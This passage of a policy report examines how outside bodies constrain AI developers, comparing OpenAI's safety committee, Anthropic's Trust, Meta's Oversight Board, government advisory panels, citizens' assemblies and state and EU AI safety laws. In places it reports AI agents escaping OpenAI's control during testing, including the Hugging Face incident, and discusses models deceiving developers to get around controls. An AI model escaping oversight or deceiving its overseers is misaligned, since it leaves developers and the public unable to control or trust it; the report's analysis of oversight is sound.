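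Kolter said in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Their main effect was to make those powers harder to take away. OpenAI can't end the California agreement without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The wording still leaves some doubt about how secure the committee's authority is. The Foundation promises that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but it also promises to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority. OpenAI could argue that it only has to give notice before making such a change.

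### Two requests for delay

When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. But in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain. He also said that the committee had held up other models by asking questions or requesting more data before its final review, and that the company had never pushed back.

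This sworn testimony from the person who ran the committee is some of the best evidence that an oversight body has changed when an AI company released its models. By his account, the delays followed from the committee's requests. The informal delays are also significant, because they show that a company that needs the committee's approval has to answer its questions first. OpenAI's Expert Council, by contrast, could ask any number of questions about erotic chat without delaying anything.

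But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for better safeguards would both count as formal delays. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's leaders may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have made only requests they didn't mind granting. And OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission, so testimony that the nonprofit's committee was slowing releases helped its case. That motive doesn't suggest the testimony is false, but it makes dates and details more important. OpenAI could publish them for models already on sale without revealing much of value to a competitor.

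### What the committee knows and who helps it

Under the California agreement, Kolter must receive the information the company's board regularly gets, plus anything else that board receives about the safety and security of AI. He will learn of a problem this way only if executives tell the company's board about it, and Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the board.

The committee could look for problems itself if it had the staff, and the terms of the agreement put it in a strong position to get them. The company must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded in November 2025, the lawyer Tyler Whitmer urged the committee to hire its own team because its four members were part-time directors overseeing one of the world's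 fastest-moving companies. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain, which Whitmer co-writes, found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone working solely on oversight, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money.

On 27 June 2026, in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. Someone on the committee's own staff might have questioned that advice, or the decision to restart the tests after the outage in early July, if they had known. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports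 that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by September.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to restart the tests. The power to halt releases doesn't obviously apply, because OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage. The approval right is broader and seems to also cover safety practices during development, but its scope depends on a contract between the company and the Foundation that OpenAI has not published.

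### One year after the agreements

| Commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Met in September, about six weeks before the deadline |
| A public report, at least once a year, on progress towards the mission | No sign of the first one |
| A contract giving the committee an approval right | Terms not public |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | Terms not public, and no known staff dedicated to oversight |

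The new director is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

California's text included a promise that one "current" director would serve only on the Foundation's board, which might have meant removing someone from the company's board. Christiano was new, so his appointment did not change how many directors sat on both boards. Delaware's version requires only that two directors, including the committee's chair, serve solely on the Foundation's board, and his appointment clearly satisfies it. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment, accepts that OpenAI met the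 requirement, but calls this the bare minimum. It counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's.

A reasonable argument for the overlap is that directors who know the business can ask better questions, and that on safety they must consider only the mission, whichever board they are sitting on. But a director who knows that a delay will cost the company a lot of money can't easily set that knowledge aside. The rule also applies only once somebody has decided that an issue is one of safety or security, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it decides this.

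Some directors have further business ties. In July, the OpenAI Foundation announced David Vélez and Robin Vince as members of both boards. They run a bank and a financial services company that OpenAI features on its website as customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, who was on the safety committee in November 2025, has held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. These ties make the committee's secrecy harder to defend, because outsiders can't see how such directors handle a conflict of interest. The ties are not evidence that any director put money ahead of safety.

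The mission report could have provided some of this information. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use it to explain when the committee had delayed models and what it knew before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had completed its restructuring by the end of October 2025, but it had published no report by early September and does not appear to have published one since. Any future report may not contain much. Mint points out that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms, and California's agreement requires only that the report "demonstrate" progress.

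Whitmer worried that the committee's members would lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. Christiano's appointment makes that less likely, though he has only one vote. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that OpenAI and the rest of the industry were not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify from outside. The committee is difficult to judge this way, because almost everything the public knows about how it has used its powers comes from Kolter's testimony.

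The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, names the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI had earlier called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the state's lawyers obtain OpenAI's internal records, they may learn how many of the losses of control the committee heard about at the time.

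### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had already been one of the first five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, and he left it in 2024 for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The Trust is meant to let people with no financial interest in Anthropic choose some of its directors. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors in consultation with the company.

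The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove certain directors. Its share of the seats was to grow in stages, from one in five at the start to a majority by November 2024. It elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. The directors it had chosen became a majority only in April 2026, when it elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time, but for well over a year they had not filled enough seats to control the board as planned.

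The Trust has less direct control over releases than OpenAI's committee. If the trustees learned that Anthropic planned to release an unsafe model in three days, they could raise their concerns with the directors they elected, but they couldn't order the company to wait. The directors would decide for themselves, and replacing them would take longer than three days. The Trust is better suited to changing who leads the company over several years than to stopping a particular launch. Even then, a board that dismissed Anthropic's chief executive could face a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced.

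Since April 2026, the Trust has had more immediate powers over external reviews of Risk Reports. These powers let the trustees get an expert opinion without employing a research team. However, they exist only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust. If the board removed them, trustees who objected would have to rely on the directors they had elected.

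Almost every publicly known use of the Trust's powers has been one of those elections. The Trust did not request a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, as thezvi noted, and there is no public case of it removing a director or opposing a release. It may have had more influence in private, since executives have reason to listen to people who choose a majority of the board.

Amendments to the Trust ordinarily need the agreement of the trustees and the board, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this in 2023 as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. It said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power, but didn't state the percentages. OpenAI's investors had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten and bargain, whereas Anthropic's have a formal way to overrule the trustees. That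 could prevent a chaotic weekend like OpenAI's, but it also means the trustees can act independently only while they avoid antagonising a supermajority of stockholders.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders a narrower power that they use regularly. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, decides whether the company was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Meta must carry out these decisions unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes. Meta may reject them, but it has promised to reply publicly within 60 days. Meta pays for the Board through a separate trust, so it can't simply cut off the money after a decision it dislikes.

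In June 2023, for example, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his political opponents with violence. It also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as required, but two months later it declined to suspend the accounts.

Meta follows the Board's recommendations more often than that case might suggest. The Board had made 191 recommendations by April 2023, and it reported that Meta had fully or partly implemented, or was making progress on, about two-thirds of them. In late 2025, it reported that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300. These are the Board's own figures, and a request to translate a rule into another language counts as much in them as a request to change how Meta treats politicians. The Board also has a category for recommendations that Meta says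 it already follows but has not published proof of following, which is a sensible precaution against taking credit for things Meta would have done anyway.

The Board has had the least influence on Meta's largest decisions. In January 2025, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. In April, the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and not saying publicly whether it had first assessed the effects on human rights. The Board could recommend that Meta study those effects, but it could make binding decisions only about individual posts.

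Meta can obey the Board on individual posts with little effect on its business. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, and holding back just one can lose it much of its lead, so letting outsiders make binding decisions about releases is a far greater concession. OpenAI has formally granted this power, but to a committee of its own nonprofit's directors that meets in private. Meta's Board publishes its decisions with reasons, and anyone can look up which recommendations the company rejected.

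## What advisory and participatory bodies in government achieve

Governments often have to publish the advice they reject, so researchers can compare what experts or ordinary citizens recommended with what officials then did. Companies rarely publish such advice. Government officials also answer to voters, parliaments and courts, so a public advisory body probably has more influence than a company panel with the same formal powers.

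### How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence, usually in public, and vote. The committees usually vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The FDA can reject their advice.

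Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions by November 2022 matched the committee's majority vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 meetings where the researchers could compare the two. Earlier studies they cite found 72% agreement on new drugs from 1997 to 2006 and 78% across votes from 2008 to 2015.

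Researchers disagree about whether the FDA or its advisers are stricter. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that, in the 2008–2015 study, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers after 23% of favourable recommendations and less restrictive in 19% of cases. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA approved drugs against advice more often than it refused them against advice. The figures for new drugs suggest that much of the difference comes from how long researchers wait before counting the FDA's decisions.

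| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 (15%) | 5 of 147 (3%) |
| Committee against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

When the FDA approved a drug, it typically did so 74 days after a favourable advisory committee vote or 700 days after an unfavourable one. Many companies probably used the longer wait to collect better evidence, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overruled the committee. But the FDA seldom called the committee back to look at the new data.

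### Why agreement is not influence

Much of the 88% agreement would exist even if the FDA ignored the votes. Committees backed 71% of the new drugs in the later count, and the FDA approved 78%. If the two sets of decisions were unrelated, they would still have matched in about 62% of cases (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). Even agreement above that level may not reflect influence, because FDA staff and advisers study the same trials and often reach the same conclusion independently.

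The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees, so it could follow all the advice it receives while seeking less of it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55% of the drugs the agency approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% of those it approved in 2021.

The FDA also writes the voting questions and fills many of the seats meeting by meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* covers 88 meetings at which half the voting members were temporary. The temporary members' recommendations matched the FDA's action in 87.5% of meetings, and the permanent members' in 80.7%. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the FDA fills its panels with people who will agree with it.

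Daval and colleagues leave open whether advisers persuade the FDA, predict what it would have done anyway, or sit on committees it has arranged to suit itself. A later review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets their results as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. That may be true, but the voting data can't establish a motive. A better test would be to record what FDA staff intended before each meeting and then look only at cases where the committee disagreed.

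The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is one such case, since FDA officials had praised it before the committee met in November 2020. The committee voted almost unanimously against it, but the FDA approved it the following June. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, one of Daval's co-authors. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, then largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer abandoned the drug in 2024. The advisers failed to persuade the FDA, but their public vote gave doctors and insurers a reason to hesitate.

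### David Nutt and the UK drugs council

British law requires ministers to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal class. The government consulted the council about cannabis in 2008 and moved the drug to the stricter class B, although the council had advised keeping it in class C. In early 2009, the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A, and the government refused.

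The council's chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, criticised the cannabis decision in a lecture that a research centre published in October 2009. In it, he also argued that alcohol and tobacco do more harm than cannabis, ecstasy or LSD. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on 30 October, arguing that nobody can both advise a government and campaign against its policy. Johnson had a point that ministers should make the decision, because drug laws depend on values as well as measurements of harm. But Nutt was repeating in public the evidence-based advice he had given ministers, and other advisers could reasonably conclude that their own posts depended on keeping quiet.

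Five more council members resigned within two weeks. In March 2010, the government published principles that protect advisers' academic freedom and under which ministers should explain publicly why they reject advice. The resignations probably helped change how ministers treat advisers. They didn't change the drug laws, and in 2011 Parliament removed the requirement that the council include particular kinds of scientist.

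### The US vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends who in the United States should get which vaccines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically accepts its advice, which then affects school requirements and insurance cover. In June 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes* (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026) quotes him as calling them a "rubber stamp" for industry profits.

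Kennedy's new panel gave different advice, declining to recommend COVID-19 vaccines even for people at high risk and voting to stop recommending most hepatitis B shots for newborns, according to the Associated Press's *Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism* (2026). Kennedy's department revised the childhood vaccine schedule in January 2026 without a vote by the panel. The government defended this in court by calling the panel a "purely advisory entity".

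That description may be legally correct, but Kennedy had gone to considerable trouble to replace the committee's members. He had something to gain from controlling it because insurers, states and doctors based their own decisions on its recommendations.

Medical associations sued, and on 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy found that only six of the fifteen current members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. His preliminary order suspended 13 appointments, the January schedule and every vote the new panel had taken, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). He held that Kennedy had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which regulates how US agencies obtain outside advice.

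The government responded with a new charter for the committee and an appeal. The charter, which Kennedy approved in April, directs the committee to look for gaps in vaccine safety research. Goodman (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.’s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee* that it also gives non-voting seats to several groups that think officials understate the risks of vaccines. Kennedy's department called the renewal routine. In June, government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system", a strong claim given that the committee only advises.

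*HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, in the pro-Kennedy newsletter tdefender, reported that by late October the appeal was still pending and the government was seeking nominations for another new panel. The committee had not met since December 2025. The court had temporarily undone the replacement panel's work but had not reinstated the dismissed experts.

### Arnstein's ladder

Besides experts such as vaccine and drug advisers, governments also consult the people a decision will affect. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, proposed ranking these exercises on a ladder of eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result.

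- **No participation:** manipulation and therapy, in which officials use a committee to win people round or to treat their objections as the problem
- **Tokenism:** informing people, consulting them, and placation, in which citizens sit on a board but officials judge whether to use their advice
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control

Most AI developers' advisory panels would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder, however good their members are. Arnstein acknowledged that eight rungs simplify reality. Her scale also measures only power, and more power isn't always better. A committee of desperate patients with full control over drug approvals might well approve drugs that don't work. But the ladder is useful for checking claims about participation, because it is based on what officials could do with people's answers rather than how many people took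 part.

### Ireland's assemblies and France's climate convention

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution began work in 2012 with 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The government had promised to respond in parliament to each recommendation within four months. Later assemblies had 99 citizens and a chair. Changing the Irish constitution requires a referendum, so some of their proposals went to the whole electorate.

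| Year | Proposal from a citizens' body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62% in favour |
| 2015 | Let people stand for president at 21 instead of 35 | 73% against |
| 2018 | Repeal the constitutional ban on most abortions | 66% in favour |
| 2018 | Remove the offence of blasphemy | 65% in favour |
| 2024 | Widen the definition of family | 68% against |
| 2024 | Replace the article on women's duties in the home | 74% against |

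Voters accepted three of the six proposals, according to official returns. Governments still chose which proposals reached the ballot and how to word them. One government promised a referendum on lowering the voting age, as the Convention had recommended, and then dropped it. The assembly had wanted to require the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government's 2024 text committed the state only to "strive" to support it.

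The assemblies were only one cause of the successful changes. Polls already showed support for same-sex marriage and looser abortion laws, and politicians may have set up the assemblies partly to share the blame. But successive governments had avoided the abortion question for years. The assembly gave the government a specific proposal and evidence that ordinary people would support it after hearing the arguments. This probably brought the referendum forward.

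After the yellow-vest protests, 150 randomly chosen people met in France's Citizens' Convention on Climate from October 2019 to June 2020 to find fair ways of cutting emissions. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to enact them directly as regulations. They made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

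Ministers and members of parliament then changed many of the others. For example, the citizens had proposed ending domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. A plan to put environmental protection in the first article of the constitution never reached the promised referendum because the two houses of parliament could not agree on a text.

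Estimates of how many proposals the government adopted vary. Reporterre, an environmental news site, estimated in spring 2021 that the government had adopted about 10% unchanged, altered 37% and rejected 53%. The government reached much higher totals by counting proposals it had adopted only in part. The citizens gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Reporterre is sympathetic to the convention, and the citizens were grading the treatment of their own work, but Macron had promised more than the adoption of weakened proposals.

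France's elected parliament had good reasons not to let 150 unelected people write its laws, and some of the proposals needed costing. Macron was wrong to promise something he couldn't deliver. In Ireland, nobody had promised to adopt the citizens' proposals, but once a referendum was called, voters made the final decision instead of politicians.

### What AI developers have asked the public

*Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (Meta, 2023) cites Ireland's constitutional process as a precedent for Meta's own consultations. Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked the public how their models should behave, but none of the three companies let the public decide.

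| Exercise | Participants | Task | Known effect on a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them | One principle added for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected | Some changes to its rules for models |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Discuss principles for chatbots | None named |

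Anthropic's exercise, run with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, gave participants the most freedom. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited a sample that reflected the country's adults by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and voted on each other's. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought training could not achieve.

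To choose among the statements, the researchers used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set that cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. Multiplying protects a minority, because a statement that one group strongly dislikes gets a low score however popular it is with the other.

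The researchers trained one experimental model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social categories. Anthropic then used one idea from the exercise in a product. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (Anthropic, 2024) records a new principle that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023.

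Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that it neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons, even though only about half the ideas in the public's list had overlapped with Anthropic's. That partial overlap does not show that the lists conflicted, since an idea missing from one list may still be compatible with everything in it. Abiri's stronger point is that publishing a document reveals a company's intentions without giving the public any authority over them.

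Anthropic has continued to consult outsiders, asking people from various fields to comment on the new constitution and since then holding discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion led to an experiment, described in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, in which Claude was given a tool for calling up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often with the tool in several internal tests, but Anthropic has not announced that it uses the tool in a product. The company also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, in which 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts (Anthropic, 2026). It named no product that it had changed as a result of the survey.

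OpenAI first paid outside teams to design methods for gathering public input on AI. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. According to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI’s moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, the teams found that public opinion could shift from day to day and that people with limited access to digital technology were hard to reach. The grants produced the tools and experience OpenAI had asked for, but no rule that it had to follow.

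In 2025, OpenAI tested its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and another AI system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt, postpone or reject (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

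As with the FDA, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence, since here it means that OpenAI's rules already matched what most participants preferred. The amendments are stronger evidence because OpenAI linked them to particular disagreements, but it never asked participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant.

The disagreements were mostly about political and sexual content. OpenAI warned that participants had judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance, the two dangers its Expert Council later raised. A short ranking task is a poor way to settle such a question, which is a good reason to give participants more time and information, as the Irish and French assemblies did. But a company can also cite the task's limits to discount any answer it dislikes.

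Participants in Meta's forums did deliberate. They took a survey, discussed the subject in small groups and then took the survey again, so researchers could see how their opinions changed. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) describes the forum of October 2023, which drew people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A year later, Meta held another forum, on AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford researchers publish the results, and Meta says it works with its product teams to "inform product and policy decisions" with them. Without a list of those decisions, nobody outside the company can tell whether a forum changed anything.

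### What gives advice weight

These cases are too few and too different to prove what makes advice effective, but some features recurred where advisers had influence or were missing where they lost it.

| Feature | Evidence from government | OpenAI's Expert Council | Developers' public exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published advice | The aducanumab vote helped outsiders resist | No public rule | Results usually published |
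| Duty to reply | Ireland's government had to answer each recommendation | No | No, though OpenAI explained some choices |
| Security against dismissal | Nutt and the vaccine advisers lacked it | None announced | Not applicable |
| Freedom to choose the question | The UK council can raise subjects itself | It may ask questions, but OpenAI sets its role | Greatest in Anthropic's exercise |
| Link to a binding vote | Irish referendums | No | No |

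The table leaves out the duty to consult because it had so little effect in Britain, where ministers sought advice on cannabis, as the law required, and then ignored it. A duty to reply demands more because officials must give reasons that others can challenge. Meta has accepted a duty to reply to its Oversight Board but not to its community forums.

Fixed terms help only if whoever appoints the advisers can't easily cut those terms short. OpenAI, for example, could appoint its council for four years and still dissolve it a month later. The American vaccine case suggests that rules on who may sit on a panel can also help, if someone outside the government can enforce them. No comparable law governs a company's private advisers, so a developer would have to accept such rules by contract or in its founding documents.

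Developers could almost immediately adopt a public record and a duty to reply. Before its next survey, OpenAI could promise to publish every proposed amendment with its decision and reasons, and to let some participants check the final wording. The company would still hold all the power, but this would avoid a public dispute like France's over who had counted correctly.

A company would find a binding vote much harder to copy because it has no electorate. The nearest equivalent would be to let advisers refer a decision to a body that can stop it. OpenAI already has such a body, its Safety and Security Committee, and could require the committee's approval for any launch the Expert Council had voted against on safety grounds.

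## Making commitments legally enforceable

A developer can withdraw any promise that nobody else enforces, including a promise to let a committee block a launch. Legislators can take that freedom away by writing safety rules themselves or by requiring companies to follow their own. American states have mostly taken the second approach, which is quicker and requires less technical knowledge but lets companies decide what the rules contain.

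### How SB 53 turns a policy into a duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. For them, the law works like this:

1. The developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it defines capability thresholds, applies safeguards and protects unreleased model weights.
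2. It must "implement" and "comply with" that framework.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved.
4. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
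5. If it breaks one of these rules, the attorney general, and nobody else, can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 makes the commitments in a developer's framework legally enforceable, but the duty is only as specific as the commitment. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, then skips the test. This would violate SB 53, whereas without the law it would only be an embarrassment. But if the framework says only that the developer "may" use an outside laboratory, skipping the test breaks no rule. The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it sets no level of risk that a developer must stay below.

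SB 53 also does little to stop last-minute changes. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's own, stricter policy requires publication by the day a change takes effect. If SB 53 had been in force in May 2025, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. The attorney general might count several violations in one release, since the law doesn't define a single violation. A lawsuit would also expose internal documents, which may worry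 executives more than the fine. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which is not known to have injured anyone, would probably qualify only if the models had deceived their developer to get around its controls and the deception had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

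### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the amended act. The European Union's AI Act differs by imposing broad duties directly. Developers can show that they meet those duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign the code but must still obey the Act.

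| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Required content | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | How it "handles" a similar list, "in detail" | Assessment and safeguards that keep risks "acceptable" |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Same | Required under the Code, with exceptions |
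| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Known penalties so far | None | Not yet in force | None |

The phrase "in detail" in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives New York somewhat more to enforce than California has. The bigger difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. If a framework said only that a company uses "appropriate" safeguards, the department could try to specify what a detailed description must include, while California would probably need a new law. New York also requires large developers to pay for the office that supervises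 them. Both states ask for regular summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. In California, a developer can choose a different reasonable schedule by giving written notice, but in New York the department must agree to it.

Europe's Code covers more kinds of harm than the American laws, which leave out large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes a measure under which signatories must apply suitable safeguards throughout a model's life so that its risks are "acceptable", which is still a matter of judgement. The Code also requires outside evaluation, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer can't find adequate experts.

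Only the European fine is large enough to affect a major release on its own. At 3% of turnover, it would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to keep its promise, a fine above $400 million was enough to make the company delay release until its safeguards were ready, even with a rival about to launch. But that result assumed a clear breach and a 50% chance that it would be discovered. A regulator that has to prove a risk was not "acceptable" may find it much harder to collect the fine.

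### One document for the law, another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to satisfy these laws. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

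OpenAI's two texts differ most in what they require when a model becomes dangerous.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (company policy) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Don't deploy if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Use inside the company | Specific safeguards before large-scale use of a High model | Covered "in some cases" |
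| Outside experts | Independent testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Rival with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | No such clause |
| Manipulation of the public | Not a tracked danger | Covered, but the approach is "exploratory" |

The legal document is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers more kinds of risk, has no competitor clause, and requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. But it describes a Tier 3 cyber model in nearly the same words the Framework uses for its Critical level, and it omits the Framework's rule to halt development.

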